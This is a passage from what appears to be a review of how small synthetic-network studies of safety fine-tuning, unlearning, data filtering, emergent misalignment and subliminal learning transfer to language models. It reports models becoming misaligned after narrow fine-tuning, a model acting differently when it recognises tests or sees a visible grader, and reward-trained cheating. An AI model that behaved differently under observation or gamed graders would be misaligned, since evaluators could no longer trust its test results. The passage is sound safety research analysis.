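Here *v*ᵢ is an input direction, *u*ᵢ is an output direction and *σ*ᵢ is the singular value. The change has no effect on an activation at right angles to every *v*ᵢ. Suppose one pair dominates, with a singular value of 4. The change then adds 3.2 along *u* for an unsafe request with a component of 0.8 along *v*, but only 0.04 for a safe request with a component of 0.01.

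The trained networks behaved much like this. Activations from unsafe requests lined up with the main input directions of Δ*W*, while the effect of Δ*W* on safe requests was close to zero. Its output directions lay mostly outside the space that the original matrix could reach, so unsafe requests produced activations that the old weights could not have produced. This is partly because the matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs fill at most a quarter of the dimensions and even a random direction would lie mostly outside them. Better evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning without any refusals, which produced changes that lay outside this space to a much smaller extent.

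As a result, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, especially in the later layers. The unsafe cluster also became long and thin. After DPO, the largest singular value of the covariance matrix of its activations made up about 62% of the total, compared with 12% for safe requests. This makes sense because all unsafe requests now had the same output.

To test the explanation, Jain and colleagues added different multiples of the weight change to the original weights, giving *W* + *α*Δ*W*. Setting *α* to 0 gives the network before safety training, and setting it to 1 gives the network after it. The clusters moved further apart as *α* increased, including beyond 1. Raising *α* above 1 made the supervised network harder to attack with little loss of accuracy on safe requests, but did not similarly help the networks trained with DPO or unlearning. Inputs that got past the safeguard produced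 activations much like those of safe requests, so the weight change barely affected them.

### Llama and refusal directions

The researchers repeated some of these measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using short requests built from a verb and an object. The chat versions of both models separated safe and unsafe requests into different clusters, but the pretrained Llama-2 did not. In Llama-2, fine-tuning changed the activations for unsafe requests more than those for safe ones. The weight change in that model lay largely outside the original matrix's output space, and extending it moved the clusters further apart.

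The clusters are the most convincing part of this transfer test. The weight results are harder to interpret because Meta had not released a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training, so the difference between the two available versions reflects both kinds of training. The small network did not have this problem because the researchers had saved its weights between the two stages.

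Later work on refusal supports this general picture but complicates it. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the activations of chat models controls refusal, and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. This resembles the dominant direction in the small network. But *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) distinguishes a direction for whether a request is harmful from one for whether the model refuses, and describes a task in which steering along them has opposite effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because a request is unclear. Steering along any of them produces a similar trade-off between refusing too little and too much, which the paper attributes to a shared core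 with additional features for each kind.

The small network's training did little to encourage these distinctions. The network learned only one kind of refusal, and nothing in its earlier training encouraged it to treat unsafe requests as a category. A language model, by contrast, learns from a great deal of text about harm before it is trained to refuse.

### Unlearning and distillation

If fine-tuning leaves abilities in place, training the model until it behaves exactly like one that never had them might remove them. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with transformers of 100 million parameters. They trained one on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, until the difference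 was almost zero.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle when both were trained on it for up to 500 steps. A network with random weights that was trained to match the oracle in the same way learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were the same when the ability to remove was multiplication and division and the one to keep was addition and subtraction. A model can therefore match the outputs of one that never had an ability and still have most of what it needs to recover that ability.

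This result also suggests a remedy. Lee and colleagues first suppressed an ability with standard unlearning methods, then used distillation, training a new network with random initial weights to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new network copied the suppressed model's behaviour without the weights in which the ability had survived, and it relearned the ability far more slowly.

Since distilling from scratch is expensive, they also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

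*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*)*θ*_suppressed + *αβN*

Here *N* is random noise, *β* sets its size, and *α* sets how much of the old model to discard. Damaging the model more made the removal harder to reverse but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method produced a model about as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. On the pretrained model Gemma-2-2B, it also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired Gemma with too little data, equivalent to 0.015% of its pretraining corpus.

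Unlearning can also miss related facts. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a transformer with 31 million parameters on invented facts about 170,000 subjects. Two of the six attributes always had the same value. They then fine-tuned the model to give a single fixed answer for the first of these. Full fine-tuning mostly succeeded but left the second attribute almost intact, so the information was still available. The model may have stored a separate copy for each attribute, so this doesn't prove that the first copy survived.

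In a version with independent attributes, making the model forget one attribute also reduced its accuracy on the other facts from about 95% to between 70% and 80%. Iofinova and Alistarh found this surprising, because the model could have kept all its knowledge and changed only its answers to one type of question. Fine-tuning therefore does not always just add a wrapper. It can damage facts that nobody wanted to remove and still leave the unwanted information recoverable.

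### Removing the data before training

Developers can instead prevent a model from learning something by removing it from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to make one group of these safeguards ineffective, but it did not affect the filtered models. The 2023 letter-counting study had warned that training on an unrelated task could accidentally remove a wrapper.

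How much filtering improves on unlearning depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To bring the largest model up to the medical performance of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed 1.5 times as much fine-tuning data after document filtering as after unlearning, and 13 times as much after filtering of individual medical tokens. Documents on other subjects often contain some medical text, which a document filter misses.

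Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens about a dangerous subject from the training data made a model better at refusing requests about that subject. After refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. They suggest that it only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

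Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. They then measured how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one:

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
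|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, the model with medical knowledge suppressed during pretraining needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning to recover it as the model trained with document filtering alone. The unlearned model had a higher initial loss on medical questions but recovered much faster, so a worse starting point doesn't fully explain the difference. The timing of suppression may therefore matter as much as the choice between suppression and filtering.

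The protection is still small in absolute terms. The larger model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and an attacker could undo the effect with about 0.01% of that amount. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, the model lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

Filtering also has limits that better filters would not remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it. In earlier studies they cite, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which need no particular facts. If so, filtering would offer little protection against the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

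## Emergent misalignment in a model pretrained on an artificial world

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can change how it answers unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to ordinary questions. They called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone cannot explain it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% on 48 that they had registered in advance.

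Emergent misalignment does not require training on code either. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

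### Why the cause is hard to isolate in large models

Insecure code and bad medical advice differ in the kind of request as well as the topic, since one user wants a program completed and the other wants to know what to do. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The rate fell in both directions, so neither format is simply more harmful. The rewriting itself may have weakened the examples.

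The test questions also differ. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations for a question before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Part of the pattern therefore exists before fine-tuning and depends on earlier training that researchers cannot rerun. A model also performs some tasks better than others, which might affect how far bad behavior spreads.

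*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations for emergent misalignment: a bad persona that the model already contains, the intentions that the training data imply, and properties of the training process. It argues that researchers cannot test these explanations against one another because the studies behind them used different setups.

### An artificial world with two answers to every prompt

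In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these factors by training a small transformer from scratch. They arranged the data in a grid, where each cell combines a domain (what the prompt is about, such as medicine) with a task (what the model has to do, such as give advice or write a summary).

In the artificial version, the basic unit is a step, which stands for a single idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own small grammar that generates strings of two to five tokens, so the same step can be worded in several ways. The network receives only these strings, not the steps themselves. A domain is a set of 16 steps with a probability for each permitted move from one step to another. A program generates each prompt by taking a random walk of three to six steps through the domain. Askin and colleagues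 measure the similarity of two domains, from 0 to 1, by how much transition probability they share.

A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the steps in the walk, and every task has two versions of its rule. Suppose that the walk visits steps 4, 25 and 46, and that a fixed division of all the steps puts 25 and 46 in set 1 and 4 in set 2. Four of the tasks then have these answers:

| Task | "Aligned" answer | "Misaligned" answer |
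|---|---|---|
| Last or first step | 46 | 4 |
| First and last steps, or the middle one | 4, 46 | 25 |
| First step that occurs once, or first that repeats | 4 | 46 |
| First step from set 1, or from set 2 | 25 | 4 |

No step repeats in this walk, so the misaligned answer in the third row follows a fallback rule and is the last step.

The prompt gives tokens that identify the task, then a wording of each step. The answer uses new wordings of the chosen steps, so the network cannot answer by copying tokens from the prompt. An answer that matches neither version counts as incoherent. Studies of language models make a similar distinction, usually by having another model score each answer for alignment and coherence, and they count only coherent bad answers as emergent misalignment.

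The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" are arbitrary, since naming the first step is no worse than naming the last. The experiment can show how a change learned in one cell spreads to others, but nothing in it corresponds to harm.

### Pretraining, alignment and misalignment

The network has the design of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Askin and colleagues trained it in three stages. In their simpler world, with five domains and six tasks, the stages were:

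| Stage | Training steps | Cells | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15,000 | All 30 | 40% aligned, 60% misaligned |
| Alignment | 3,000 | All 30 | Aligned |
| Misalignment | 10 | One | Misaligned |

After the second stage, the network gave the aligned answer at least 88% of the time in every cell. The third stage used only 160 examples. Askin and colleagues then measured how much this stage increased the rate of misaligned answers in each cell.

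In one run, they misaligned the network on a single domain with the task about steps that occur once or repeat. On that task, misaligned answers rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, although one of them shared almost no transitions with the training domain. The increase on other tasks varied much more:

| Task | Increase in misaligned answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step that occurs once, or repeats (trained) | 84–93 |
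| Most or least frequent step | 59–78 |
| Last or first step | 28–39 |
| Two tasks with answers based on position | 11–21 |
| Majority or minority step | About 0 |

A larger world allowed a more gradual comparison. Each of its four tasks was to find the first step that belongs to a certain set of 32, and the sets overlapped less and less with the one used to train misalignment. Its domains also ranged from more to less similar to the trained one. Misaligned answers spread more to tasks and domains that were more similar to the trained ones, and task similarity had the larger effect.

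Part of this result follows from the design. Each prompt starts with a label for its task but has no label for its domain, and a task's rule is the same in every domain. The network could fit the misaligned examples by changing its response to one task label, which would also change its answers to that task in every other domain. The two scales are also hard to compare, because an overlap of 0.6 between two sets of steps isn't obviously as large a difference as a similarity of 0.6 between two domains.

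The spread between tasks is more interesting because the labels differ. Askin and colleagues attribute it to similar rules, such as choosing a step by its position or frequency, but their own definitions do not fit this explanation well. About 70% of random walks this short should repeat no step, and in those walks the misaligned answer on the trained task is the last step. Yet on the last-or-first task, the network moved away from the last step and towards the first, so it had not just learned to name the last step more often.

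The majority task has almost the same answers as the last-or-first task, because it falls back on the last and first steps whenever no step fills more than half of the walk, which is nearly always. In the larger world, misaligning the network on the last-or-first task raised misaligned answers on that task by an average of 37 points and on two others by 34 and 41, but on the majority task by no more than about 5. Similar rules are evidently not enough for misalignment to spread.

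The later training may instead have partly undone the network's alignment training, which had suppressed the misaligned answers to every task at once. That would explain why the network could switch to an answer it had not just been trained to give, but not why some tasks were unaffected.

### The same grid in natural language

Askin and colleagues built a matching grid that crosses three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the 12 cells had 4,100 training prompts, each paired with an aligned and a misaligned response. In one example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks whether they can stop taking it. The aligned response advises seeing the doctor who prescribed it, and the misaligned one says the user can simply stop.

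Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B were fine-tuned on the misaligned responses from one cell at a time. In all three models, misalignment was typically highest on prompts with the same task as the training data, and changing the domain made less difference. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. The agreement between these models and the artificial one is stronger evidence than the artificial result alone, because the topic of an ordinary prompt is as clear as its task.

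The choice of cells still affects the comparison. Bad advice is dangerous in similar ways in medicine, finance and sports, but the four tasks differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. For instance, a summary has to stay close to the text. The summarisation data were also milder, because Askin and colleagues accepted responses with an alignment score below 40 there instead of 30. They also had another model rate how easily each prompt allowed a coherent but harmful answer, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment.

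### Difficulty and pretraining data

The artificial world is more useful for questions that the natural-language grid cannot address, such as whether misalignment spreads further on tasks that the model has learned well. In the simpler world, the more accurate the aligned network was on a task, the further misaligned answers to that task spread to other domains. This relationship weakened but did not disappear when Askin and colleagues divided the spread by the amount of misalignment in the trained cell. They suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations that all domains share, so changing them in one domain changes them everywhere.

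This comparison has only six tasks, and the network was at least 88% accurate on all of them. The tasks also have different rules, so accuracy may not be what matters. One could test this by training a network for longer on a difficult task without changing the rule.

The other question concerns pretraining, and here the researchers did change one ingredient at a time. They pretrained four networks in the larger world with different shares of misaligned answers, from 32.5% to 100%, and gave all four the same alignment training. They then misaligned copies of each network on one cell, using either the easiest task or the hardest:

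| Task used for misalignment | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 32.5% in pretraining | Misaligned answers elsewhere, 100% in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | About 7% | About 15% |
| Easiest | 15–18% | 15–18% |

For the hardest task, the misalignment rate outside the trained cell also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate inside it, so stronger misalignment in the trained cell does not explain the whole increase. Askin and colleagues suggest that for difficult tasks, a network needs earlier practice with the misaligned answers before those answers can spread.

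These percentages are less informative than the earlier ones because they are total rates of misaligned answers, not increases over the aligned network. In the larger world, an aligned network already gave the misaligned answer on the last-or-first task 22% of the time. A network pretrained only on misaligned answers may have kept more of them through alignment training, before it was deliberately misaligned. The averages also cover 95 cells, of which only seven share the trained task. Since there was only one network per mixture, the doubling is a reason to repeat the experiment with more networks and subtract the starting rates.

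Askin and colleagues say that repeating the comparison in natural language would cost too much, so whether the pattern holds there is unknown.

### Personas

The best-known explanation for emergent misalignment in language models is that they learn many kinds of character from their pretraining text, and narrow fine-tuning strengthens a bad one. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. They found ten features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data and could be used to control misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

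The artificial network has a direction that works in a similar way. Askin and colleagues compared the network's activations on 500 prompts before and after misalignment and extracted the main direction of change. Adding five times the typical change to the aligned network's activations reduced aligned answers across all 30 cells from 96% to 23%. Subtracting three times the typical change from the misaligned network's activations had a smaller effect, reducing misaligned answers from 42% to 32%. The artificial data contains no characters, so a direction that controls misalignment is not in itself evidence of a persona.

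Nadaf's evidence is stronger because it concerns a structure that existed before the harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical responses, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely in the same few directions. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so they may do more than connect one subject to another.

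*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes the persona account. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models were more misaligned on questions whose activations had been closer to the training data before fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73. Prompting a model to play an evil character did not produce this pattern. The misaligned models also did not all share one direction. In OLMo, the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

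In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to the persona features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and responses based on the same content did. The effect apparently depends on the form of the training text as well as on the bad character in it.

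The artificial network shows that misaligned answers can spread without personas, at least from one domain to another within a task. It helps much less in explaining why training on insecure code would lead a model to praise dictators, since both the topic and the task change. It also has no counterpart to the security-course experiment, in which the code stayed the same and only its apparent purpose changed, because the network's prompts do not express purposes. The result of that experiment is the one that explanations based on personas or intentions account for best.

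### How robust is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with insecure code, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it while preserving an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task.

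Askin and colleagues' models were far smaller but still became misaligned, probably because of their training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42% after training on medical advice.

Other findings are harder to reconcile. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on both versions of the original code data, and the educational version produced slightly more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%) than the insecure one (1.8–5.2%). Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found that about 40 good examples were enough to realign a model, which then resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the lengths matched, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Askin and colleagues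 report that aligned data from almost any cell restores alignment, but they used thousands of examples, so Rao and colleagues' result does not directly contradict theirs.

A model may also still be misaligned even if it rarely gives misaligned answers to general questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a study of three remedies, including diluting the bad data and further training on harmless examples. After these remedies, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data.

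The artificial world avoids some of these problems because a program, rather than another model, can check every answer against the two rules. But this does not make emergent misalignment in language models more robust. If the effect depends heavily on data format, model size and training length, a small network can show that one of these factors can matter, but not how much it matters in GPT-4o.

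### Subliminal learning

Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a "student" model trained on number sequences from a "teacher" model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. They called this subliminal learning and found that it occurred mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

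Their theorem explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose that both models start at *θ*₀ and that the teacher takes one small training step, which moves its weights by −*εg*. Here *g* is the gradient of the loss for the trait, such as preferring owls. The student then takes a step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. If the matrix *J* describes how those outputs change with the weights, and the student minimises squared error with learning rate *η*, its weights move by

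Δ*θ* = −*ηε* *J*ᵀ*Jg*

The loss for the trait therefore changes by approximately

*g* · Δ*θ* = −*ηε* |*Jg*|²

This can't be positive, so imitating the teacher on any input either moves the student towards the trait or, to a first approximation, leaves it where it was. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the two models no longer points along *g*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

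The theorem covers only one small step. To test longer training, Cloud and colleagues used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, while the student sees only random noise and learns to match the teacher's extra outputs. Kitkana and Arora repeated this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026). The students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, although they had never trained on a digit. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit classification, accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance, but the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

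In a similar experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75% accuracy, compared with 9.5% for students with different starting weights. The digit network is not a transformer, but here too the researchers could change the starting weights and nothing else.

Language models also need a closely related teacher for subliminal learning, but the mechanism may be different. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a student language model mostly learns a single direction that reproduces the teacher's preference, and only when training is limited to a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) likewise found that the effect disappeared when all of a language model's weights were trained. The digit students, however,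 acquired their ability through ordinary training of the whole network.

Askin and colleagues tested how misalignment passes between language models when the training responses look safe. They had a misaligned teacher supervise an aligned student, which was a copy of the original model. In one version, the teacher only scored text that the student had written. The student still became misaligned. The teacher largely determined which tasks and domains were affected, and the training data determined how strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, this kind of supervision raised the average misalignment rate from 7% to 67% with ordinary prompts on many subjects, but only to 25% with mathematics problems.

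## What carried over to language models and what the small setups leave out

The seven cases led to different kinds of claims, and researchers tested some claims on language models much more rigorously than others. The experiments on sequences have three rows in this table because the three claims drawn from them had different outcomes.

| Case | What the researchers knew exactly | Claim from the small networks | Result in language models | Strength of the test |
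|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Every feature and how often it occurs | Networks store more sparse features than they have dimensions | Loss fell with width almost as predicted | Medium: a numerical prediction, no intervention |
| Modular addition | The rule and every possible input | The network adds by combining angles | Periodic features contribute to sums, but Llama answered calendar questions with decimal addition | Strong: interventions |
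| Sequences: copying | The lowest achievable loss | A pair of attention heads copies repeated text | The same kind of heads exist, and models predict repeated patterns much worse without them | Strong: ablation |
| Sequences: regression | The rule behind each prompt | Attention layers run gradient descent on the examples | No result from the original study | None |
| Sequences: belief states | The correct belief after every token | Activations encode beliefs in a predictable shape | The same geometry appears for artificial sequences in a prompt | Medium: interventions that have a simpler possible explanation |
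| Board games | The board after every move | The network reconstructs the board and uses it | Models track some hidden states, but not consistently | Weak: mostly probes and behaviour on other tasks |
| True and false statements | Which statements are true | A truth direction forms because falsehoods cluster, and normalisation makes it readable | The direction exists and affects answers, but normalisation does not seem to create it | Strong for the direction, medium for the mechanism |
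| Safety fine-tuning | Every ability the network had beforehand | A small weight change diverts unsafe requests | Chat models also separate safe and unsafe requests | Medium: no clean comparison of weights before and after safety training |
| Emergent misalignment | Both answers to every prompt and all the training data | Bad answers spread mainly within the trained task | Three models showed a similar pattern | Weak: behaviour only |

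Findings about what small networks represent carried over to language models more often than findings about how they compute. Periodic number features, belief geometry and truth directions all turned up in language models, but the account of how the small network produces or uses each of them is disputed, unconfirmed or apparently wrong for the larger model. A likely reason is that the data strongly influence which representations are useful, while the computation also depends on what else the network has already learned.

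Some of the cases in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Researchers already knew about truth directions, reversible safeguards and emergent misalignment in language models when they built the small versions, so they could choose designs that reproduced these effects. A match between the small and large models would be stronger evidence if it had been predicted in advance. Induction heads support the approach better, because researchers described them in two-layer models and then looked for them in larger ones.

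### What "the same mechanism" can mean

No two networks have the same weights, so a claim that they share a mechanism has to specify what matches. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Axis | What the two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component does the same job |
| Positional | It sits at a similar depth |
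| Developmental | It forms at a similar point in training |
| Relational | It works with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | It has a similar geometric form in the weights or activations |

Induction heads meet the first four criteria. They copy earlier tokens, tend to appear at similar relative depths, form at similar points in training, and depend on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token.

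Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads. He measured how much each head attended to the preceding token, averaged over the words of ten English stories. The measurements covered four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each. In all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. It appeared somewhat earlier and became stronger in the larger models. The heads' positions were much less consistent.

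This comparison was easy because the models had nearly the same design and were trained on the same text. Some of the axes are hardly usable for comparing a network trained on random letters with a language model. Two billion tokens of English and two billion tokens of a repeated alphabet are not comparable amounts of training, and "the second layer" means something different in a network that has only two. Function, relations between components and geometry are easier to compare.

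Papers often describe three different results in similar words. The copying experiments found the same circuit in small models and language models, meaning components that do the same job and are connected in the same way. The experiments on addition, beliefs and truth found the same kind of representation, but not necessarily the same steps for computing it. For emergent misalignment, the artificial network and the language models shared only their behaviour.

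How a safety researcher can use a result depends on whether the language model shares the small network's circuit, representation or behaviour. If the circuit is the same, researchers can use the small network to predict what will happen when they switch off a component in the language model. A shared representation helps them choose what to probe for, but it can mislead them about the rest of the computation, as the circle of months did. Shared behaviour is mainly a reason to look for a shared cause.

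### Missing data, tasks and self-knowledge

Most synthetic data are too orderly to represent real text well. In the first superposition experiments, features formed pentagons and tetrahedra, but when features occurred together as words do, they formed clusters and circles instead. Researchers can add such correlations, but they know less about the correct answer as the data become more like real text.

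The small networks also have few tasks competing for their capacity. A network trained only to add numbers mod 113 doesn't have to share its neurons with other tasks, such as translation. Unlike Llama, it also has no previously learned method of addition to reuse. Training a small network on several tasks would help, but a handful of tasks would still be much less varied than a language model's training data.

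Self-knowledge is harder to add to a small setup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda pointed out that current models know that they are language models and that someone may be monitoring their reasoning. This can make a safety test unreliable. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

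A later experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model's beliefs about grading can also limit how far bad behaviour spreads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in environments that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. But it misbehaved on other requests if the prompt announced that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

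A researcher could give a small network a token that means "graded" and reward it for behaving differently when the token is present, similar to the absent supervisor gridworld. This would reproduce the conditional behaviour but leave out what makes the problem difficult, which is that a language model can infer from subtle clues that it is being tested.

### Small transformers with actions and rewards

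Most of the networks in the seven cases never receive a reward, so they cannot show how an agent exploits a badly chosen one. This is their main disadvantage compared with gridworlds, which researchers still use to study reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese.

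Their theory had predicted that training would move from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable one. An observer who saw only the middle stage might conclude that the agent wanted to reach the corner. The researchers knew the best policy, so they could tell that going to the corner was an intermediate step in learning to find the cheese.

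Small transformers can also learn from rewards. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, first trained them from scratch on 9 million written games, then used reinforcement learning. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the exit, and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. But in a share *ν* of cases the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer does. Both kinds of failure produce the same message, "nothing". After *k* failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

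π(*k*) = *ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) × 0.2ᵏ)

If only one attempt remains, the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is therefore the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. For *ν* = 5%, this happens after two failures:

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Preference for the hammer before reinforcement learning | Preference afterwards |
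|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The scripted player in the training games switched tools with probability π(*k*), and the network learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then moved the network towards the better choice in both situations. It didn't make the network favour the key, even though the key earns most of the rewards.

The result changed when the training games rarely showed a player switching in time. When players did so in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch with the usual amount of training. Reinforcement learning made the network even less likely to try the hammer. Where the switch was more common, most runs learned it either for all nine tested rules or for none.

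Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed. Their training method, GRPO, has the network make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the differences are zero and the network learns nothing from that group. Success depended on the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won. A run with about 35 such groups expected had an even chance of learning to switch.

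A rough calculation shows why the number of groups matters more than the number of attempts. The usual budget of 102,400 attempts can cover 25,600 problems in groups of 4, or 400 problems in groups of 256. With *ν* = 5%, about 1,280 of the locks have changed in the first case and 20 in the second. If each attempt on a changed lock has a 2% chance of switching in time and winning, both arrangements produce about 102 wins, but the wins fall in about 99 groups when the groups are small and at most 20 when they are large. In one of the paper's experiments, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, and only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Repeating the same 400 problems eight times raised the result for groups of 256 to 10 of 10.

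The researchers could set how often the training data showed the switch, which nobody can do for an existing language model. They also calculated the chance of very rare actions exactly, whereas someone sampling from a model might never see them. The count of successful groups remained the best predictor across 12 changes to the training recipe or model size, although the number needed varied. Nobody has yet tested whether these results transfer to language models. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, but it could not play whole games reliably enough for reinforcement learning.

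Their world also has only one score. The network is rewarded for leaving the room, which is also what the designers want, so it cannot earn reward by doing something undesirable. A version with a second, hidden score would be closer to the original safety gridworlds.

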